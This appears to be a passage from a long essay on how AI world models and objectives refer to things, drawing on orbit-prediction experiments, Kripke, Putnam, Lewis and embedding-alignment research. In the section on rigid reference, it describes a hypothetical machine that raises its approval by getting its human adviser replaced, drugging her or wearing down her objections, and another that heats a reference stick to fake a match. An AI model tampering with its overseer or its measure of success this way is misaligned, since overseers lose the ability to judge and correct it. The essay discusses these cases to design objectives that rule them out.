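The same paper offers a possible explanation from the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers further trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. A network can predict the legal next moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones.

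Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the further training may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they trained the whole network further, the correlation was 0.05. They attribute the loss to narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. The further training left information about mass intact but weakened information about speed and distance.

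This is a serious objection to the test on our solar system, but it applies less to the second test, because the stars in those 9,000 systems had many different masses and the laws were still wrong. The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for Newtonian mechanics than it looks. A planet's last two positions and its next one are enough to estimate its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that predicts the next position well should therefore carry some information about force, whether or not it uses Newton's law.

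Part of the failure may come from how the network received its data. Liu and colleagues note that it divided each axis into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear readout of the bins' positions had an R² of only about 0.86. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave a similar network positions relative to the star and trained it to predict how its own internal state would change as a planet moved. They then trained it further on 25 force values per orbit. The average agreement between predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. The improvement is clear, but the result is still far from Newton's law and comes from a single pretraining run of each network.

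Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. They gave each model five orbits with the force at 10 of 450 points, but didn't tell it that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor. The best models are now much stronger, so this small test is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### What a capable agent must learn

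*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to point the other way. The result concerns an agent that sees the complete state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and receives goals such as reaching certain states in a certain order, or achieving either of two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

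Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem shows that one can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the number of steps in the goal and is greater than 1. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and its first action commits it to one option. A competent agent picks the more likely one. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where its choice switches, which gives an estimate of how often the lever opens the door.

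The result requires long-term goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The method can still work when the assumption about competence does not hold. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

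The theorem is consistent with the orbit experiment because the two papers mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues mean the probabilities of moving between observed states, while Vafa and colleagues were testing for a hidden structure of masses and forces that the orbit network would carry over to a new question. The orbit network takes no actions, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the network's nearly perfect predictions of position already gave it something close to the first kind of model. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities, and that the agent may not use them to plan. The probabilities also do not determine the causal direction between two variables at the same moment.

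An agent's behaviour can therefore encode more than the part its designers call the world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested TD-MPC2, a system that learns to predict its own internal state and to earn reward. On the cart-and-pole task, a version that received one image at a time plus the true velocities earned a reward of 865, while a version that received the full state earned 878. The R² of internal predictions 30 steps ahead was only 0.05 for the first version, compared with 0.83 for the second. In related tests, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the internal predictions alone. Agents with poor predictions then performed much worse. Each agent had learned a single task, so it did not need the broad competence that the theorem assumes.

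Suppose an agent deals with the adviser competently enough for the theorem to apply, with her two scores, suitably rounded, as the observed state. Its behaviour would encode how likely each pair of scores is after anything it might do. The model with M and L and the model with V and W can both give these same probabilities. The agent could then achieve any goal about the scores without a variable for her judgement of merit, and its choices among such goals would not show whether it had one.

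## Names fixed by their causes

The adviser's clients can talk about her judgement without knowing what goes on in her head. Philosophers have given two main accounts of how this is possible. Either the speaker has a description in mind and the word refers to whatever fits it, or the word refers to something that has the right causal relation to its use.

### Descriptions that fit the wrong person

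The description theory of names, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a name abbreviates a description, such as "the last great philosopher of antiquity" for Aristotle, and refers to whatever satisfies it. As *Reference* (Devitt, 1998) explains, the theory shows how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative even though both names refer to Venus, since one describes a star seen in the evening and the other a star seen in the morning. It also shows how "Vulcan does not exist" can be both meaningful and true, since "Vulcan" abbreviates "the planet between Mercury and the Sun" and no planet fits that description. In a later version of the theory, a name is associated with a cluster of descriptions and refers to whatever satisfies most of them.

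In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from around 1970, Kripke objected that speakers often know too little about a person to supply such a description, or believe the wrong things. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, but they still refer to him when they use his name. In Kripke's most famous hypothetical, a speaker has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man called Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt fits the description, so the theory implies that the speaker's word "Gödel" refers to Schmidt. Kripke thinks it obvious that the speaker is still talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him. Similarly, many real speakers know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of Peano's axioms, which Richard Dedekind discovered first, but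 they still refer to Peano when they use his name.

A defender could change the description to "the man whom people credit with the proof". But if everyone used the name that way, nobody would have credited any particular man to begin with. Peter Strawson suggested that a speaker can borrow a reference, as in "the man Jones calls Cicero". Kripke replies that speakers may misremember where they got a name. Suppose someone learns "Cicero" from Smith, who means the Roman orator, but later thinks it came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The borrowed description picks out the spy, but according to Kripke the speaker still refers to the orator, because the name came from Smith.

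### From the first naming to later speakers

On Kripke's account, a name begins with a baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people hear the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A speaker later in this chain refers to the thing first named, even if everything he believes about it is false. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Devitt adds that people who later meet the bearer tie the name to it again, which may help explain how a name's reference can change even though the original baptism cannot.

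A causal chain is not enough by itself to fix what a name refers to. The name "Santa Claus" leads back to a historical saint, but children who use it probably don't refer to him. Kripke also imagines a teacher who tells a class that "George Smith" squared the circle. The teacher uses the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be a neighbour's. The pupils probably don't now have a false belief about the neighbour. Kripke offered no exact conditions for reference and said that he was giving a better picture, not a theory. His account also assumes that speakers can intend to keep a name's reference the same. This is reasonable for human speech, but a designer who wants a machine's objective to follow a causal chain has to write the conditions down.

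### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that name kinds of thing, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some people speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes and seas, falls as rain and quenches thirst is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, rather than H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures it is indistinguishable from water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that on Earth it means H₂O.

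Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, when no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. His counterpart on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings and thoughts, so both men associate the same descriptions with "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, and so "'meanings' just ain't in the head". If somebody handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong, though nobody alive could show it.

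The explanation is how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", assuming that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water. Something is water if it is the same liquid as those samples, and finding out what makes it the same may take centuries of research. A speaker doesn't need to know the answer, or even be able to recognise what the word refers to. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but his words "elm" and "beech" still refer to different trees because other people in his community can tell them apart.

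An example from Putnam suggests that "gold" kept its meaning as the tests improved, rather than meaning whatever passed the tests of the day in ancient Greece. He imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold but that modern tests exclude. In some experiments it would behave differently from the rest of Archimedes' gold, perhaps separating into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks that Archimedes, after watching this, would have concluded that it might not be gold. If so, Archimedes already used the word for whatever shared the nature of his samples, and his tests were only a means of finding it.

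Two learners could be in the same position as Oscar and his twin. Both store the list 0, 1, 4, 9 and have the same internal state, but one camera films the original box and the other films the copy. If their symbol for the box works as a name does, it refers to a different box in each learner, even if the data don't identify the box. But neither learner can tell the boxes apart, and an outsider's knowledge of what a symbol refers to doesn't affect what a machine does. To make a machine look after the box it filmed, a designer has to build the causal history into the objective, and the machine needs some evidence of that history, such as a record of where the camera stood.

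### Keeping the reference fixed

Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The US President in 1970" picks out Richard Nixon, but if Hubert Humphrey had won the election it would have picked out Humphrey. "Nixon" picks out Nixon even when we imagine that he lost. Putnam expresses the difference for "water" with two definitions:

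- For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in W.
- For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

In a world where the glass contains XYZ, XYZ is water by the first definition but not by the second. Putnam holds that people who point at a glass and say "this is water" intend the second.

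A description can also be made rigid, as in Devitt's example, "the person who, in the actual world, is the last great philosopher of antiquity". The philosopher David Kaplan introduced the operator "dthat" for this purpose. In every possible situation, "dthat [the cause of these data]" refers to whatever caused the data in the actual one.

Suppose a machine's objective is that the adviser approves its accounts. If it does careful work, the present adviser will approve with probability 0.7. It could also get her dismissed and replaced by someone who approves everything. If "the adviser" means whoever fills the role, replacing her raises the probability of success from 0.7 to 1. If the phrase means the present adviser, replacing her doesn't help, because the newcomer's approval doesn't count.

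The word "actual" also needs a date, because once the machine has replaced her, it is the actual adviser. In Kripke's example of the metre, which also uses a date, someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a stick S at a time t₀. The stipulation fixes what "one metre" refers to, but it does not make the two phrases synonymous, because the stick would not have been one metre long at t₀ if somebody had heated it.

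The same example suggests that it matters what the objective holds fixed. A machine told to make a rod as long as stick S could cut the rod carelessly and then heat the stick until the two matched. Heating the stick would be useless if the machine were told to match the length S had at t₀. Similarly, a rigid reference to the adviser rules out replacing her, but not drugging her or wearing down her objections, because she would still be the same person. To rule those out, the objective has to refer to how she judged at a stated time, before the machine could influence her.

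A machine can use a rigid term before it has determined what the term refers to. Putnam argues that we can imagine evidence that would convince us water isn't H₂O, but that if water is H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible situation. Similarly, a machine might assign an 80% probability to Anna having typed a set of labels last year and 20% to Ben. It should then score each plan by Anna's judgement with weight 0.8 and by Ben's with weight 0.2. It should update these weights when it gets new evidence about who typed the labels, but use the same weights for every plan it considers, because nothing it does now can change who typed them.

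### One sample, many kinds

Pointing at a sample doesn't settle which of its kinds one is naming. People attached the word "horse" to a few animals, but as Devitt notes, each of those was also a mammal and a vertebrate, and perhaps a pet or an investment, so causal contact with a horse is contact with something of all these kinds. Names of individuals raise the same difficulty, since anyone who meets Aristotle also meets a part of him and a brief stage of his life. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the difficulty is to explain what makes it true that we named the animal as a horse and not as a mammal.

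*Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) describes the hybrid theory that Devitt and Kim Sterelny adopted in response. The person who introduces the word must also have some description in mind, such as "species of animal". The description need not single out horses, because the person's contact with them also helps fix what the word refers to. But the hybrid theory brings back some of the trouble with error. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars, and thought we should then say that cats had turned out to be robots. If "cat" had been introduced for a species of animal, we would have to say instead that there are no cats. The description also uses words, such as "animal", whose own reference must be explained. Devitt himself points out that at some point a word must therefore connect to the world directly.

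Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that the problem is an illusion, because causes in general produce their effects through only some of their properties. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, for example, the beaker breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Deutsch then imagines a man called Adam who meets a strange animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The animal causes him to say this because it is an elephant, not because it is loud or grey, so the word refers to elephants even if Adam has no particular description in mind.

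Papic replies that causation rarely singles out one property. A natural test of whether a property mattered is whether the effect would have happened without it. The beaker would have survived if the liquid had been cold, but perhaps also if the glass had been thicker. A breakage can have several causes, but the word "elephant" must refer to one kind. The animal's size and location pass the test, since Adam would have said nothing if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, yet they are not part of what the word refers to. Being an elephant may even fail the test. If Adam had already decided to give the name to the next animal he saw, he would have given it to a mouse. His intentions do pass, since he would not have spoken without meaning to name something. Papic sees no good reason to deny that the content of these intentions helps fix the reference, once the intentions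 count among the causes.

A defender of the purely causal view could instead look for the property that explains most of the others. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, hunting and fur, while being a mammal explains only the fur. This test rules out some candidates, but the answer depends on which features one counts, and it does not distinguish the cat over its whole life from the cat as it is today.

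Papic's objection matters a good deal for a machine with a camera pointed at the adviser. The image comes from a person, an employee, a human body and one afternoon of somebody's life, and its causal history doesn't determine which of these the machine's pointer refers to. But a designer can state which kind is meant, and does not have to explain how the first speakers of a language referred to things without descriptions. The machine must then already have an adequate category of persons, and the pointer will fail if the thing on camera turns out to belong to some other kind.

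### Phlogiston and the cause of burning

In a footnote, Kripke reports a remark by Robert Nozick that brings the two accounts closer together. If someone stated exactly which causal relation makes a name refer to a thing, then "the thing that has this relation to my use of the name" would be a description that fits the thing. Causal descriptivism accepts this and holds that words refer through descriptions of causes. Kripke doubted that anyone had such a description, since he did not claim to have stated the relation himself. A causal pointer in a machine has to be such a description. It shares a problem with other descriptions of this kind, because the word "cause" in it must itself refer to something. Putnam later built a sceptical argument on a similar worry.

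A description of a cause can also give a word a referent it shouldn't have. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials give off. The usual view is that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. But if it had meant "whatever causes combustion", it would have referred to oxygen, and the chemists would have been right that phlogiston exists. A theory of reference should therefore allow for words that refer to nothing.

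Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* starts from Stathis Psillos's proposal that a term refers to x if and only if x causes certain phenomena in the way that a description D specifies. On this account "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because nothing causes burning by leaving the material that burns. D has to contain enough that the term doesn't refer too easily, but not so much that nothing fits it. For example, early physicists thought that electrons always have a definite position and momentum, which quantum mechanics denies, but presumably they were still talking about electrons.

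Hao makes D exactly true by tying it to the experiment. D lists the properties by which the thing produced the phenomena and gives instructions for setting up the experiment in which it appeared to have them. Early physicists detected electrons in cloud chambers, which make the tracks of particles visible. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum (Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2), but a cloud chamber's measurements are far too coarse for this to matter, so electrons in one appear to have definite positions and momenta. The instructions for building the chamber remain correct when the theory changes, and a chamber built from them today still detects electrons.

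The approach gives a plausible result for Joseph Priestley. In 1774 he focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that supported breathing and burning much better than common air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it. Hao concludes that Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described his experiments. He had isolated oxygen, and what he reported about its effects was true.

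These verdicts depend on which beliefs go into D. Hao leaves out Priestley's false belief that the gas lacked phlogiston, but includes the belief that phlogiston escapes from burning materials, which is also false. If D included the first belief and left out the second, "dephlogisticated air" would refer to nothing and "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen. There is a reason for Hao's choice, since Priestley could identify his gas by its effects without the theory, while phlogiston had little to identify it apart from the theory. But the causal facts don't determine which beliefs belong in D, so someone has to decide for each term.

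Hao also considers a man called Smith who finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds his teacup destroyed. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, for example from teeth marks, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup. Hao takes this to mean that Smith never named anything. One could also say that he named the culprit but cannot recognise it again. Naming the culprit would hardly help a machine in the same position, because the machine could not use an objective about the culprit's future if it could not find the culprit.

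### Writing a pointer to the adviser

Suppose a designer has 200 answers typed by an adviser and wants a machine to follow the judgement of "the cause of this text". The adviser caused the text, but so did her keyboard, the client who asked the questions and the manager who hired her. The designer therefore has to specify which kind of cause is meant, such as "the person whose judgements these answers express". This excludes the keyboard and the manager, but for other objectives it may still be unclear how far back along the causal chain to look.

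The designer must then decide what happens if nothing fits the description. Putnam says that if someone defines water by pointing at a glass that turns out to contain gin, the definition fails and some fallback applies. If an automatic reply program wrote all 200 answers, "the cause of this text" would refer to the program, much as "whatever causes combustion" refers to oxygen. "The person whose judgements these answers express" would refer to nobody, so the machine would need an instruction to stop, ask, or use another record. If a colleague wrote three of the answers, the phrase would still refer to the adviser under a rule that only most of the answers must come from one person.

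Two people may also have shared the account equally. Putnam discusses a similar case, the word "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say that there are two kinds of water. The ambiguity matters more for the account than for jade because the two people may give opposite advice, so the objective has to state whose judgement counts or how to combine the two.

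Finally, the designer has to choose whether the name refers to the actual cause or to whatever would be the cause in the situation under consideration. "The person who typed these answers before 1 March" refers to the same person whatever the machine does next, whereas "whoever types the answers" can refer to someone new when the staff changes. An office might prefer the second, because otherwise the machine will go on following an adviser who has retired. The office would then need some other way to keep the machine from influencing who gets the job.

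## The argument that no amount of theory fixes reference

Any description used as a pointer contains words that need referents of their own. Three arguments suggest that adding more descriptions can never settle what those words refer to.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that we learn only the structure of the outside world from perception, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related, and not what the parts or the relations are like. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

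Suppose all we know about three unseen objects, a, b and c, is that some relation puts them in order. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. The set (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) puts a first, b second and c third, and five other sets produce the other five orders. All six sets exist if there are three objects, whatever the objects are like, so all we really know is that there are three objects. The same goes for more elaborate structures. Given enough objects, we can assign each one a place in the structure and define the relation as holding between the objects in the right places.

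The argument assumes that we know only the relation's structure, and that any set of pairs counts as a relation. If we know that the order is by weight, only one of the six fits (unless some weights are equal), but then we know what the relation is as well as its structure. A learner's world model has a similar weakness if it specifies only that some hidden quantities, related in a certain way, produce the data. Beyond its predictions, such a model specifies little more than how many things there are.

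### Putnam's permutations

Putnam applied a similar argument to a whole language. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, introduces it with a detective who uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The new name gets its referent from words that already refer to things. The detective could also introduce two names together, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher", through a theory about both. Global descriptivism extends this to every word at once, so that words refer to whatever makes the speaker's total theory true.

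The argument's first premise is global descriptivism. The second is that a consistent theory has many interpretations that make it true in almost any world with enough things. If both premises hold, a consistent theory can hardly be false, and its words have no definite referents. Lewis points out that the theory could still be wrong about how many things there are. Newman objected that this number was also all that Russell's view allowed us to know.

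Suppose an office contains only Anna, Ben and a page of answers. Anna is an adviser and typed the page, and Ben did not type it and is not an adviser.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | Anna | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | the page |
| "the page" | the page | Anna |
| "is an adviser" | applies to Anna | applies to Ben |
| "typed" | relates Anna to the page | relates Ben to Anna |

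Under the permuted interpretation, "Anna typed the page" is still true, because "typed" now relates Ben to Anna. "Ben typed the page" is still false, because "typed" doesn't relate the page to Anna. Every other sentence in this vocabulary also keeps its truth value, including sentences built with "not", "and" and "every". The method works for any permutation, provided we reinterpret the predicates to match the names. There are six such interpretations for three things, counting the usual one, and more than three million for ten.

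A different reinterpretation can make a mistaken theory true. For example, someone might believe that Ben, not Anna, is the adviser and typed the page, when in fact Anna is the adviser and typed it. This theory is false on the usual interpretation, but true if "Ben" refers to Anna, "Anna" refers to Ben, and the other words keep their usual meanings.

Adding sentences about what could have happened doesn't fix reference either. In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) describes an interpretation that Putnam constructed for "A cat is on the mat". Under this interpretation, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, but the sentence keeps its usual truth value in every possible world.

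### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined a sceptic who questions what a person means by "plus". Douglas (2018) summarises the argument in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic says the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person always meant "quus". The quus of x and y is x + y if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

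The two functions agree on every sum the person has done, just as x² and its rival agreed on the first four trials of the box. But with the box, the problem was to predict what it would show next. Kripke's sceptic can accept that the person will say 125, and asks what makes 125 the correct answer, given what the person meant before.

Kripke rejects several possible answers. If the person once learned a rule for adding, the words of the rule are open to the same doubt. A disposition to say 125 doesn't settle what the person meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what somebody meant, but it can't supply the fact that would make one of them true. Kripke concludes that there is no such fact.

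A calculator has a similar problem. Suppose its circuit keeps only the last eight binary digits of each result. It gives 125 for 68 + 57, but 44 for 200 + 100, because dropping the first of 300's nine binary digits subtracts 256. Either it adds and sometimes makes errors, or it correctly adds modulo 256. The circuit diagram explains the 44 but doesn't establish whether it is a mistake.

### Just more theory

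The obvious reply to Putnam is that causes fix reference. "Anna" refers to Anna because someone gave her that name and other people picked it up, as Kripke described. This reply is less convincing for "plus", since numbers don't cause anything. Douglas suggests that a word's causal history determines which uses other speakers will accept, and that they wouldn't accept "plus" being used to mean quus. But speakers have only accepted finitely many uses, so the sceptic could presumably reinterpret those too.

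Putnam answers that the causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that its words need interpreting like any others. In the office example, the permuted interpretation can also change the meaning of "caused" so that the word relates Ben to our uses of the name "Anna". The sentence "Anna caused our uses of the name 'Anna'" is then true, even though "Anna" refers to Ben.

Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with the theory that describes it. The constraint is that a name must refer to something that really has the right causal connection to its use. Ben doesn't have that connection to "Anna", and reinterpreting "caused" doesn't change what Ben did. Devitt had made the same reply in 1983, and Putnam accused such realists of begging the question. Lewis observes that a sceptic can challenge the words of any answer, so even a true answer can't win the debate. Lewis seems right.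 Putnam's argument shows that adding sentences cannot by itself fix reference, but it doesn't show that nothing else fixes it.

By 1997, Devitt thought the causal reply was incomplete. The word "cat" has causal connections to dogs as well as cats, so one could define another relation, reference*, that links "cat" to dogs. The reply therefore has to explain why reference matters more than reference*. Devitt's answer is that reference helps explain what people do. Suppose a woman near her cat Nana thinks "I love that cat" and strokes Nana. Saying that her thought refers to cats helps explain why she does this, but saying that it refers* to dogs does not. Devitt admits that the details of the causal relation are still missing, including an answer to the qua problem.

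### Constraints in a machine

Putnam's complaint becomes a practical problem for a machine if its designer only writes the constraint in the objective instead of building it into how the machine works. Suppose the objective contains the sentence "'The box' means whatever caused these images". The learner has to connect "caused" to a relation in its world model. If it picks the wrong one, it will take "the box" to mean the wrong thing, and a second sentence explaining "caused" could go wrong in the same way.

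A cable from the camera to the machine's memory carries images from this box and not its twin, whether or not the machine has a concept of causation. If the machine can also turn the box's dial and watch the display, it can test its predictions against the actual box. Lewis's distinction does apply here, because the machine can conform to a causal constraint without representing it.

But the cable only determines where the images come from, not whether the objective concerns the box or the images. The designer could add code that accepts a variable as the target only if it lies upstream of the image in the learner's causal graph. This excludes the image, but the designer wants a variable that is upstream in the world, and the graph may be wrong about which variables are. Several hidden variables may also pass the check, as both M and V would in the example of the adviser's scores.

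Putnam's permutations are in one way less of a problem for a designer than for a philosopher, because reinterpreting a machine's symbols doesn't change its circuits or movements. If the machine reliably brings papers to Anna, saying that its symbol for her refers to Ben doesn't help explain where the papers go. The designer should worry about an alternative target that would lead to different actions, such as the display instead of the box.

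### Natural properties and short programs

Lewis thought that what a word refers to depends partly on the candidate referents themselves, because some classes of things reflect real similarities while most are arbitrary collections. He took this, rather than causation, as the basic constraint. Philosophers call it reference magnetism, since it is as if natural classes attracted our words. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and green things a more natural one than grue things. (Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.) The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the fundamental ones. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances giving words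 natural referents with making what people say true.

As *Lewis on magnetism* explains, the naturalness constraint is meant to make some sentences false that would otherwise come out true. For example, "Ben typed the page" would be true if "typed" could stand for any set of pairs that includes the pair of Ben and the page. Naturalness counts against such a set. But it doesn't rule out swapping the referents of "Anna" and "Ben", because Anna and Ben are equally natural. Lewis would handle names with causal descriptions, such as "the person my uses of 'Ben' come from". Naturalness would make the causal words in the description refer to real causation, so the description would pick out Ben.

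A simplicity prior also penalises length, but it compares programs, whereas Lewis compares interpretations of the same words. The prior gives less weight to quus than to plus if the program for quus needs an extra condition, and evidence can later overturn this preference. Putnam's permutation changes what a world model's symbols refer to but leaves the program the same, so its length and prior weight don't change. A designer could also count the length of the assignment of symbols to things. A permuted assignment might then take longer to state, but the designer would need to state each assignment in a language whose words already referred to those things.

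Program length also depends on the language. The choice of language matters less for predictions as data accumulate, but no amount of data can help decide between two interpretations that fit all possible data equally well. Lewis would say that the right language is one whose basic words name fundamental properties, which physicists discover rather than choose. A designer could build such a language into a learner, which would then prefer natural properties without having a theory about that preference.

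This answers the charge of "just more theory", but the language would be right only if the physics is correct. Programming languages are not designed to name fundamental properties, so a short program need not describe anything natural. A cat, let alone a person's judgement, would have an extremely long definition in the vocabulary of physics. Lewis accepts that cats are far from fundamental but thinks arbitrary classes are much less fundamental than cats.

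### Matching embeddings without a dictionary

The permutation argument reinterprets the relations along with the names. If the relations stay fixed, far fewer interpretations may remain. Suppose three towns are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, and a map shows three unlabelled dots 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. Only one of the six ways of matching dots to towns preserves the relative distances. If the towns were all the same distance apart, and the dots were too, all six would.

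Language models provide a much larger test. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Different models produce incompatible embeddings of the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. For each pair of models, the system received one model's embeddings of a million short passages and the other's embeddings of a million different passages. It learned to produce translations that another network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, that returned to the original when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between texts.

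The researchers then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time, and the other methods they tested did about as badly. When two models shared a base network, their embeddings usually matched without translation, so those results are less impressive.

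On medical records, the method's accuracy in translating between different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. For one pair of models, removing any one of several parts of the training method reduced accuracy from 91% to about zero. Training was also unstable, and the researchers selected the best of several runs. Still, 8,192 texts can be matched in an enormous number of ways, and structure alone was often enough to find the right one.

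In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses results of this kind to argue that language models' words can refer. If models learned only how words relate to other words, the argument goes, nobody could use them to extract a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. Researchers have extracted such dictionaries, so Søgaard concludes that the models must have learned more. Søgaard adds that Newman's objection doesn't apply because the measure of similarity between embeddings is fixed, so one cannot choose the relation freely.

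The reply to Newman is sound as far as it goes, and it explains why vec2vec can work. The argument about dictionaries is weaker, because if words within each language relate to one another in similar patterns, those patterns might be enough to match words across the two languages, even if neither model had learned anything else. Søgaard claims only that the evidence supports "weak" reference, meaning reference to other representations of the world, such as those in an image model, rather than to the world itself.

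The main objection is that matching two sets of representations doesn't connect either of them to the world. Two models trained on eighteenth-century chemistry would presumably both place "phlogiston" near "combustion", and one could match their embeddings of the word even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models doesn't determine what their internal states represent. Establishing what they represent would also require showing how each model uses those states and what counts as success or error. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that there is a shared structure but suggest that it may come from the training algorithms, human brains or conditions on Earth.

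Researchers also disagree about how much structure models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, but that the trend towards overall similarity largely disappears after a correction for chance similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found good agreement between images and text about broad classes, but less about the order of items within a class. A version of Newman's problem can also arise here. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that saying representations agree becomes almost trivial if one ignores enough of their differences.

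A model's words might instead refer to the world through their causal history. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that the words in the training text already have histories connecting them to things, and that a model's words may inherit those connections even if the model has no access to the histories. If so, a model trained on the adviser's letters could use her name to refer to her, though it might still be unable to tell her letters from a forger's.

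## Which link in a causal chain is meant

A word or thought has many causes, so a theory that explains reference by causes has to select among them. When someone sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light changes the state of the retina, and the retina sends signals that lead to the thought that a dog is there. The light and the retinal state also caused the thought, but the thought is about the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how philosophers have tried to explain why in purely causal terms, without relying on anything that already has a meaning.

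A fox at dusk can also make someone think that a dog is there. We would call this a mistake, but if the thought is about whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox at dusk" and is true. The disjunction problem is to explain why it means "dog" instead, since otherwise no thought could be mistaken. The distality problem is to explain why the thought is about the dog and not about a nearer cause, such as the retinal state.

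In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober picture the disjunction problem as a question about a single moment, because "dog" and "dog or fox" can both be true of the same animal at the same time. The distality problem, as they picture it, is about causes that occur in sequence. The choice between the box, its display and the camera's image is a distality problem. The qua problem remains even after one has picked the dog as the cause that is meant, since the dog is also a mammal.

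### Why statistics favour the near cause

Perhaps the thought is about whatever it depends on most closely in the statistics. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about another on average. Let D be whether a dog is present, S whether the retina is in a certain state, and B whether the person has the thought. If D is connected to B only through S, the data-processing inequality states that D carries no more information about B than S does. The proof adds up the information that D and S carry together in two ways:

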